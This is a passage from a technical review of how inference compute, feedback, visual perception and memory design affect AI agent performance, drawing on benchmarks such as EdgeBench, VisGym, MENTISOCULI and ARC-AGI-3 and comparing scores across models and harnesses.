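A higher step limit doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, raised the search limit of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 10 to 100 on questions about obscure facts. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.6%, but the agent made only about 14 searches on average under the higher limit. When the harness displayed the remaining budget after each call, accuracy was 12.8% with the limit of 10 and 14.6% with the limit of 100. Lee and Choi found that small models on OSWorld also gained little from larger step limits and more often declared success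 too early. In programming, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports significant gains between 25 and 150 turns, with a plateau beyond 125.

Forcing an agent to keep working helps only up to a point. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, replacing each attempt to stop with an instruction to continue. Most improved at first and then leveled off or got worse, and some fluctuated from the start. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last significant gain came when the history reached 112,000 tokens. With longer histories, agents sometimes failed on problems they had solved with shorter ones. Feedback from a stronger model raised the scores, but they still leveled off or declined. A model may use a long history less well than a short one, even though an extra observation can't in theory reduce the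 information it has.

Voting at each step has also had mixed results on a larger model. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* tested it with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On 165 WebArena tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate action per step to 43.2% with ten, and 20 brought no further gain. On 300 tasks from real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, possibly because similar actions split the vote. When the model instead reasoned over five candidates and picked one, success on those 300 tasks was 27.4%, compared with 20.2% for a vote among five. The model still had only one view of the page for each decision, so this gain came from using the same information better.

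The longest runs come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, programming, office work and other fields, with regular feedback on what they submit. The benchmark leaves out tasks that are mainly visual, including the operation of graphical interfaces. The average score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve. Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far closely follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

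S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β is the steepness. Progress on single tasks is far less regular. In one run, an agent reconstructing a published gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

*EdgeBench* also separates the value of keeping observations from the value of trying more often. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 scored 43.0, while the best of six fresh two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Both allowed 12 hours of feedback in total, but each restart discarded what the previous run had found. The folder example shows the same gap. Eight independent guesses, each checked, find the file with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%, because some guesses repeat. An agent that remembers which folders it has opened always finds the file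 within eight guesses.

### Feedback that can detect the fault

On the 15 programming tasks in *Interaction Scaling*, methods with feedback came to outperform both reasoning alone and independent attempts as the token budget grew. The independent attempts leveled off at 86.7%, even with a perfect selector that used the scoring tests to pick a working program whenever there was one. The test results were used only for this selection, so the model never saw an error before writing its next program. A harness that fed test results back to the model, and divided the work between a writing role and a reviewing role, solved every task.

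Several details weaken the comparison. At the smallest budget, the independent attempts were well ahead. Giving reasoning a larger share of the budget raised the score for reasoning alone from 73.3% to 86.7%. In the same single-run comparison, the two-role harness scored 93.3%, solving one more task with fewer tokens. The agent also got its feedback from the same tests that determined its score, so it could fix exactly the faults that lowered its score.

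*Interaction Scaling* argues that feedback must be "grounded", meaning that it comes from an instrument that observes how the product behaves rather than from a model's opinion of it. The instrument must also be able to detect the fault in question. To test this, the researchers gave the agent one kind of feedback at a time on the programming tasks. The agent solved 13 of 15 tasks with its own critique, 13 with a critique plus a linter (a tool that inspects code without running it), and 14 with test results. The one-task difference is negligible, but the agent needed only about 2,600 tokens per task with test results, compared with roughly 7,100 with either of the other two kinds of feedback.

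Slides revised after a vision-language model reviewed screenshots of them had more layout defects than the originals. Feedback from a program that measured the position of every element and reported overlaps and overflows reduced the average number of defects from 1.25 to 0.33 per slide. The same kind of feedback reduced defects by 74% in figures, 47% in web pages and 40% in animations.

Vision models were also poor judges of the finished work. One rated 14 of 15 dense scientific figures perfect from screenshots, but the measuring program found only 3 of the 15 free of defects, so at least 11 of the approved figures were faulty. Screenshots cut off whatever ran past the edge, and the model missed small overlaps. But the researchers had given it a checklist about content, which explains part of the disagreement. The measuring program's scores are not independent either, because the program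 also guided the revisions, and the harness kept the best version. The researchers have not yet tested whether people prefer the results.

Neither set of tasks shows much about controlling a computer or a robot. A program's behavior follows from its text, so a model with enough computation could in principle predict the result of running it. Test results spare the model some of that work and also provide facts about what the tests require. But a model cannot deduce the location of a hidden file from what is on the screen. The model in *Interaction Scaling* also writes a complete product, receives an exact report and revises the text. It never has to find a button, keep track of what its earlier clicks changed, or act before something moves.

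Trying things out is also riskier where the agent can't undo its actions. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model simulates the effects of possible actions before taking any, and inspects the real environment without changing it when it is unsure of an effect. The simulation has the same limits as other reasoning, but each inspection can add a fact. These inspections are still limited to what the agent can perceive, which for many desktop agents is a screenshot.

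## Errors in reading the screen or scene

A separate network, the visual encoder, processes a screenshot before the language model can use it. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) describes the usual design. The encoder divides the image into small blocks of pixels, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection module then converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. One image can produce thousands of these tokens, and the language model reads them alongside the prompt's text.

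Fine detail can disappear before an image reaches the language model. Many systems shrink large images to limit the number of tokens. If a harness shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, an icon 24 pixels square becomes 8 pixels square. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, that icon fills only a sixteenth of one patch, and its surroundings fill the rest. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of reasoning over the smaller image can restore the lost detail.

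The model writes a click as text, such as the function call mark(x, y), and the harness moves the pointer there. If the coordinates refer to the shrunken image, the harness has to multiply them by three, which turns an error of 5 pixels into one of 15. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a post by developers of a model for operating screens, describes an older method called set-of-mark. A small specialized model draws a numbered box around each button and field it finds. The language model then picks a number, as the web agent of Shen and colleagues did, but it can't pick an element that the small model missed. The developers also complain that AI companies rarely publish the image resolution, coordinate system and prompt behind their scores, or whether the model could zoom in.

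### Three kinds of error

An agent that has to click "Save" can overlook the button, mistake "Save a copy" for it, or choose the right button but give coordinates outside it. A sharper image helps most with small elements that the agent overlooks. Reasoning about what each button does may help it choose between similar ones. Coordinates that are slightly off will often still hit a wide button, but not a small toolbar icon or a moving character in the video game League of Legends.

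Visual grounding means linking an instruction to the right place in an image. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced most grounding errors to high image resolution, which makes positions imprecise, and to intricate interface elements, which are easy to confuse. Finding the right region and hitting the right pixel also seem to be separate skills. *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (2025) combined two models that each averaged below 4% accuracy alone. Together they reached 36% when one scanned the screen and the other located the target.

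Grounding has improved quickly. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests it on high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications, where targets are small. When the benchmark was released, the best model scored 18.9%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists scores without tools of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Each is the model's best score at any effort setting, so the list does not show how much reasoning contributed.

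### How perception limits the gain from reasoning

A simple model shows why these errors matter for inference compute. Let g be the chance that the agent reads the scene correctly, and q(C) the chance that it then makes the right decision after using compute C. If a misread scene always leads to failure,

success = g × q(C)

With g = 0.6, raising q from 0.7 to 0.95 lifts success from 0.42 to 0.57. Even perfect decisions (q = 1) would raise it only to 0.6. Raising g to 0.9 while q stays at 0.7 gives 0.63, which is more than any amount of reasoning could achieve with g at 0.6.

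The formula is too pessimistic where a misreading does no harm. For example, an agent can misread a price and still click the right checkout button. The formula also fails if g depends on compute. Reasoning may lead the agent to re-examine, zoom in on or crop part of the image. If this corrects a quarter of the misreadings, g rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and success with q = 0.95 is about 0.67, above the old limit. But longer reasoning may also make the model attend less to the image, which would lower g. If g fell below 0.44, the agent would do worse than at the start, even with q at 0.95.

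Researchers can estimate g by giving the model the same task in text. If the text leaves nothing to misread and q stays the same, g is the success rate with images divided by the success rate with text.

### The same tasks in images and in text

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduced 17 interactive environments, including mazes, jigsaws and a simulated robot arm, and tested 12 models on them with 70 runs per task and difficulty level. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of runs at the easy level and 26.0% at the hard level. Four of the puzzles also had text versions, which drew the scene with keyboard characters.

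GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with text as with images. By the ratio above, its g on those puzzles would be only 0.25 to 0.33. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one puzzle, worse on another and showed no significant change on the other two. Two open models did badly with either version, so they would have gained little from better vision alone. All the models did better with the image on a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation. The text version drew the digits with keyboard characters, which distorted them and made them harder to read than in the picture.

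VisGym normally gives the agent text feedback on whether an action worked, for example that it hit a wall. When Wang and colleagues removed this feedback from four tasks, every tested model's average success fell. The next image still showed the result of the action, but the models made less use of it than of the text. Showing them a picture of the solved puzzle at the start greatly improved success on some tasks but lowered it on others, because the models misjudged whether the current image matched that picture.

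More direct evidence comes from *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which examined 200 failed runs of one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with about 4 billion parameters. Two people labeled the errors independently, then settled their disagreements. Most failures occurred because the model either did not reliably extract the state of the environment from the image or misunderstood the rules and the effects of its actions.

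The audit can't show how much better reading would help, since a model that reads the scene correctly may still misunderstand the rules. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave the untrained model extra text. Adding the key facts about the scene raised its success on single-turn tasks from 13.5% to 31.7%, and its partial-credit score on multi-turn tasks from 10.7 to 20.9. Explaining only the rules raised them to 19.8% and 16.1. Reading errors were a large part of the problem, but even with the key facts written out, the model still failed about two thirds of single-turn tasks.

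They also tested the untrained model on six puzzles in both forms. The last column is the estimate of g from the simple model.

| Puzzle | Text | Image | Image ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sudoku | 55.2% | 41.7% | 0.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 47.6% | 32.8% | 0.69 |
| Counting rectangles | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.59 |
| Addition table | 16.5% | 7.8% | 0.47 |
| Rotating a grid of values | 72.5% | 25.0% | 0.34 |
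| Reading a grid in a spiral | 76.2% | 18.8% | 0.25 |

The loss is largest on the two grid puzzles, which are easy once the values are known but require the model to read every value correctly. If a grid has 16 values and the model reads each correctly with probability 0.92, it reads the whole grid correctly only about 26% of the time. So g can be low for the whole scene even when accuracy on single elements is high. Training on each puzzle separately raised average accuracy to 70.4% with text and 48.4% with images. On the two grid puzzles, the trained models scored more than 90% with text but still only about 45% with images.

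### More reasoning on visual puzzles

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether more reasoning makes up for poor use of an image. The benchmark has five kinds of visual puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with 30 puzzles per level. Solving them requires mentally folding paper, fitting shapes together or moving pieces. In Rush Hour, the player moves parked vehicles to let a red one leave the lot. The vehicles stand at odd angles and off any grid, which makes the scene hard to describe briefly.

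At their highest reasoning settings, the models did much worse than people. Five doctoral students, including two of the paper's authors, solved more than 60% of the hardest Rush Hour puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the students would have with 5 to 10 seconds per puzzle. Across the benchmark, all the models scored at or below chance at the hardest level, and most could not reliably beat chance at the easiest level on four of the five kinds of puzzle.

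Zeller and colleagues then described the Rush Hour puzzles in text, listing each vehicle's center, size, angle and direction of movement. With the text, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as the people who had seen the picture, even though the models had to calculate possible collisions from the numbers. With images, raising the reasoning setting made GPT-5.1 use 13 times as many reasoning tokens on average, but its accuracy hardly changed at any level. The simple model predicts this if g is low and doesn't depend on compute.

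However, the text version may remove more than reading errors, because exact coordinates let a model update positions by arithmetic instead of imagining how the picture changes. Models that can draw pictures often failed to benefit even when the researchers gave them correct images of the intermediate steps. The low success with images therefore reflects trouble using pictures as well as reading them. With 30 puzzles per level, the experiment could also have missed a gain of several points from extra reasoning.

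### Attention to the image during long reasoning

Longer reasoning could lower g through a model's attention. For each token that it writes, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. If token i has score sᵢ, the share that goes to the image is

a_image = Σ_image exp(sᵢ) / (Σ_image exp(sᵢ) + Σ_text exp(sᵢ))

As *Look on Demand* (2026) explains, a long chain of reasoning adds terms to the softmax denominator while the number of visual tokens stays fixed. If all tokens had equal scores, an image of 1,000 visual tokens with a 200-token text prompt would receive 83% of the attention weight at first and 19% after 4,000 reasoning tokens. Real scores are not equal, and a model can learn to give the image higher ones.

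Sammani and Deligiannis measured attention in eight open models with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Since low attention doesn't prove that the image is useless, they also deleted all visual tokens partway through the answer. Deleting them after 50 tokens cut the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, a set of visual logic questions, from 51.6% to 27.9%. Deleting them after 200 tokens cut it to 46.0%. In the other 31 combinations of model and image benchmark, deleting them after 200 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

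On some of the benchmarks, most answers had apparently ended by then, so the deletion could not have much effect. The answers were also at most 2,048 tokens long, much shorter than many chains of reasoning in current models. Still, the results suggest that these models get most of the information they need from the image early and then rely on their own written description of it. This saves memory if the description is correct, but later reasoning is unlikely to catch any mistake in it.

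Work on hallucinations (statements about things that are not in the image) fits this explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found that less than 4% of the final answer's attention went to the image, compared with the reasoning, and that hallucination rates in the reasoning and the answer rose together. Hallucinations were about five times as common where the reasoning was associative. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models pay less attention to the image than the models they were built from. But when the reasoning contained no hallucination, the answer almost never did either.

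Longer reasoning affects some kinds of error more than others. *MM-THEBench* (2026) links longer reasoning chains to more hallucinations in the reasoning that follows perception, especially in larger open models. This is only a correlation, and harder questions may cause both the long chains and the errors.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in 14 models, most of them now old. Reasoning lowered average performance by 4.6% on visual grounding and 4.8% on counting objects. It raised performance by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images, where the models first described each image and then reasoned over the descriptions. In terms of the simple model, grounding and counting leave less for reasoning to improve, while on the other three kinds of task the gain in q outweighed any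 loss in g.

Jin and colleagues also looked for passages in which a model doubted its own work. Doubts about the argument grew more frequent until the middle of the reasoning, while doubts about the image grew less frequent from the start. When the researchers blurred the part of the image that held the answer, the models expressed more doubt but still rarely declined to answer. In one example, however, OpenAI's o3 noticed that part of the image was unclear, zoomed in, found no usable detail and declined to answer.

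### Zooming and cropping

A crop can be a new observation in the sense of the previous section if the harness cuts it from the full-resolution screenshot, because the model then receives detail that was missing from the downscaled version. The method in *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) zooms in on the likely target before clicking, without further training. It brought the open model UI-Venus-72B to 73.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a leading result at the time.

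*Perceive-Reason-Code* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long documents, built on the open model Qwen 3.5 27B. The agent writes short programs that crop and enlarge part of a page, and a separate call to a vision model then reports in text what the crop shows. One question asked for the difference between two figures on a crowded chart. From the whole page, the vision model misread the figures as $978.42 and $190.57, so even correct subtraction would have given a wrong answer. After the agent cropped and enlarged the chart, the vision model read $2,287.07 and $238.19, which gave the correct difference of $2,048.88.

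The developers removed parts of the system in turn and scored each version on 80 questions, with eight runs per question. The score gives some credit for answers that nearly match.

| | Vision model reports in text | No separate vision calls |
|---|---|---|
| With code | 41.9% | 22.3% |
| Without code | 27.2% | 20.9% |

Without code, the agent could ask only about whole pages. With code but no separate calls, it loaded images into its own history, took about 30 steps per question and usually hit the step limit. A version that could search the recognized text of each page but not see the images scored 14.7%. The full system beat the version without code by 36 points on engineering drawings but by only 1 point on slides, where reading the page once is usually enough.

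A better vision model raised the score by about 8 points when the reasoning model stayed the same. With the same vision model, the score rose from 21% with a reasoning model of 4 billion parameters to 42% with one of 27 billion. The developers conclude that perception limits these results and reasoning does not, but their figures show that the reasoning model also has a large effect. It decides where to crop and when to distrust a reading, so a better one can raise g as well as q.

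Zoom tools help little when the image is already legible. Zeller and colleagues designed their puzzles to be readable at ordinary resolution, and access to tools did not meaningfully improve performance on Rush Hour, although the model often cropped and resized the picture. They ran that test at a low reasoning setting, so it is unclear whether the model would have used the tools better with more reasoning. A model may also choose the wrong tool. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to use tools on visual problems, it tended to pick calculators and other text-based tools.

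Extra looks also take time. The document agent needed about 13 steps per question, compared with 5 for the version that asked about whole pages, and it had to wait for each report before making the next crop. Longer runs were slightly less likely to end in a correct answer, probably because the agent took more steps on harder documents.

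## Keeping track of state, and the ARC-AGI-3 results

An agent that reads every screen correctly can still fail if it loses track of what it has learned. In a puzzle game, it may need to remember where it last saw an object that is now out of view, what each control does, which part of its plan comes next and which ideas have already failed. It can look at the screen again to find visible objects, but it has to keep track of the rest from step to step.

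In the notation of the first section, let mₜ be the agent's memory at step t. The model chooses an action from this memory and the current observation, and the harness then updates the memory:

aₜ = π(mₜ, oₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, oₜ, rₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the model, rₜ is the reasoning it wrote at step t, and f is the harness's rule for what to keep. If f drops an observation, later reasoning over the memory can't restore the lost facts, by the data-processing inequality. If f keeps the observations but drops the reasoning, the model can rederive its conclusions, but it has to spend tokens doing so at every step.

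Most harnesses use one or more of these methods:

- Full history: the harness resends every earlier observation and action. The agent loses nothing, but a long run is expensive and eventually exceeds what the model can read at once. Some harnesses then cut off the oldest part.
- Notes: the model writes down what it considers important, and the harness copies this text into the next prompt. Notes are short, but they help only if the model picks the right facts.
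- Retained reasoning: the harness keeps the model's private reasoning, which users normally don't see, in the conversation between calls.
- Compaction: a summary replaces the older part of the conversation, as in the long runs of McFadyen and colleagues.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as an interactive successor to its static puzzles. It consists of 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the objects are, what the controls do and how to win. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules that the player learned in earlier ones. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo or click one cell of the screen. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow reasoning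 does no direct harm.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The public games are easier than the rest, and developers can tune a system to them, so scores on the public games are not comparable with scores on the others.

The score rewards an agent for needing few actions. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent earns

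S = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The credit stops growing once the agent uses about 13% fewer actions than the baseline. An unfinished level earns nothing. Within a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and no game can score above 100%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. To limit costs, ARC Prize ends a run when the agent has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level.

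For the baselines, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play in a test center in San Francisco. The technical report gives totals of 486 participants and 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. So each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person can't solve them all. The results table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts on the public set, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so a score of 100% is well above what an average participant would get.

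### Numbers in place of pictures

People see the games as pictures, but the official harness gives models text. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each observation as a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, each representing one of 16 colors. Because the model receives the exact value of every cell, it can't misread a small icon or lose detail when the harness shrinks an image, though it still has to work out which cells form an object. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a model can explore, learn rules and keep track of them, but weak evidence that it can read a real screen.

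Some other harnesses supply images. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) includes image files in its version of the games and treats a version without them as a different test environment.

Early tests also suggested that the text format was not the main obstacle. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run Python code to search and transform its own history. On another public game, it scored 0.0% with or without the Duke harness. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built around a few known games don't reliably work on new ones, and excluded them from its official leaderboard.

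### What early models failed to carry forward

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and a beta version of Grok 4.20 0.10%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by these two models. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis relied on separate runs in which the model was prompted to describe its thinking.

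The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one action rotated the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two, and it scored 0%.

In other runs, the models mistook a new game for an old one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and used up actions testing rules that didn't apply.

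Models also completed levels without understanding why their actions worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a seven-level game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game, in which the first level was worth up to 3.6%.

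In most of these runs, the agent noticed the change on the screen but continued with a wrong or incomplete understanding of the rules. ARC Prize attributes this to the models. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then went back to considering others.

### Memory settings that tripled a score

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), though it was tested at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. A few days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its own model's difficulty to the harness.

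OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 frames, but games can last for hundreds of actions.

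OpenAI then retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. On the public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score. It also doesn't report a separate score for each change, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

A simple count shows how better memory can save that many tokens. Suppose a model needs r tokens to work out the rules of a game and another d tokens to choose each action. Over n actions it writes

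n · (r + d) if the harness deletes its reasoning

r + n · d if the harness keeps it

With r = 3,000, d = 500 and n = 100, the first agent uses 350,000 tokens and the second uses 53,000. The first agent uses nearly seven times as many tokens without learning anything more. Some of the compute that a benchmark records as reasoning may therefore be the result of poor memory.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its approach by arguing that provider-specific settings would make comparisons between models unfair. ARC Prize has since started publishing results both with and without such settings. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, from a Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and compacts long conversations.

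### GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at every effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the semi-private games and costs for the whole set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
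| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the score rises by 45 points between low and maximum effort, so extra reasoning can help agents a lot on an interactive task. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores lie within 3.2 points of each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. Better memory improved the score more than the highest effort setting did. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting (public games included) that it solved with both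 harnesses.

Astra's notes may explain part of the gain from effort with the Standard harness. The model invented a compact notation for each game. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Others list the lengths of moving parts, or the order in which to extend and retract them. In the Standard harness, the model keeps what it has worked out only if it writes it in its notes, so extra reasoning could improve both the next action and the notes for later ones. ARC Prize has not tested this separately.

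The score with no reasoning breaks the pattern because it is twice the score for low effort. According to the original instructions to models, the harness carries the whole visible reply to the next turn. If that still holds, Astra may have kept more of its thinking by writing it in visible replies when it could not reason privately. The difference could also be partly due to chance. With 55 games, a score can have a standard error of up to 7 points, so the 18-point difference is about twice its standard error if the two runs are independent.

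### Why the highest effort cost least

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the cost fell, but it's probably because an agent that understands a game needs fewer actions.

Suppose people need 40 actions to finish a level. An agent that has worked out the rules may finish in 20, while one that hasn't can continue until ARC Prize stops it at 200. Suppose also that reading the prompt costs 10 cents per action, and that reasoning adds 2 cents at low effort and 20 cents at maximum effort. If the confused agent uses low effort, its run costs 200 × $0.12 = $24. If the other agent uses maximum effort, its run costs 20 × $0.30 = $6, a quarter as much, even though it does ten times as much reasoning per action. Gemini 3 Flash Preview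 showed a similar pattern in the desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

An agent that can't complete a level never reaches the next one, so failing early can also make a run cheaper. This may be why low effort, which scored much lower than medium effort with the Standard harness, also cost less.

The cheapest run, Astra at maximum effort with the adapter, cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

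### A flat curve near the ceiling

The nearly equal scores with the adapter are not evidence that reasoning is useless, because almost every game is solved and the test has little room to record an improvement. One of 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the full range of 3.2 points is less than two games, and the 1.3-point drop from high to maximum effort is less than one.

The scoring rule can also give equal scores to effort settings that differ in efficiency, because an agent gets the same credit for using half as many actions as people as for using 13% fewer. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, and beat the baseline on 96% of levels. Another setting could have used far more actions and still scored the same. The costs suggest that the number of actions did differ, since maximum effort cost 26% less than no reasoning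 while the score hardly changed.

Setting effort to "none" also doesn't remove all deliberation, because the model can still plan in its visible text and learn from every new frame. Harder games might again produce different results across effort settings. ARC Prize describes the current games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and as unrepresentative of open-ended work.

### Scores in November

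Several models are now at or near the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used the adapter for its 100%. With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives a Standard score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 16 points above GPT-6 Astra's in September. The Standard harness can still show differences between leading models that the adapter no longer shows.

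The same list shows that success on static puzzles is a poor predictor of success in the games. An agent must find its own examples in ARC-AGI-3, whereas ARC-AGI-2 provides all the necessary ones at once.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
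| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 2 points apart on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap. GPT-5.6 had the highest static score of the five models but one of the lowest interactive scores. OpenAI's experiment showed that at least part of its difficulty with the games came from the harness discarding earlier information.

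### Programs and files as memory

An agent that can run code doesn't have to keep everything in its prompt. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by the Duke group. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and added others for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with observations, so Astra could detect when its account of the game was wrong.

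Zeng and colleagues built a harness around this idea. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better result, so the figure includes the benefit of extra attempts.

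NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. However, the 30% matches ARC Prize's score on the semi-private games, while the 100% is for the easier public games, so the agent system can't account for the whole difference.

Results on unseen games are lower but still substantial. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs offline on a single graphics card with a compressed open model. Its agents test ideas in short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The files remain when the conversation grows too long and a new one starts. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any single one, so the result can't show how much the files contributed.

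### Models that revise their own harness

If memory matters this much, a model might raise its score by improving its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* on the 25 public games, using nine combinations of model and effort setting with three independent runs of each. In every run, the model wrote a complete harness from a minimal starting point and played five games with it. It then received the code, scores, costs and records of play, and could revise anything. After a second round of play and revision, Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated all three versions of the harness on the other 20 games, on which the model had received no feedback.

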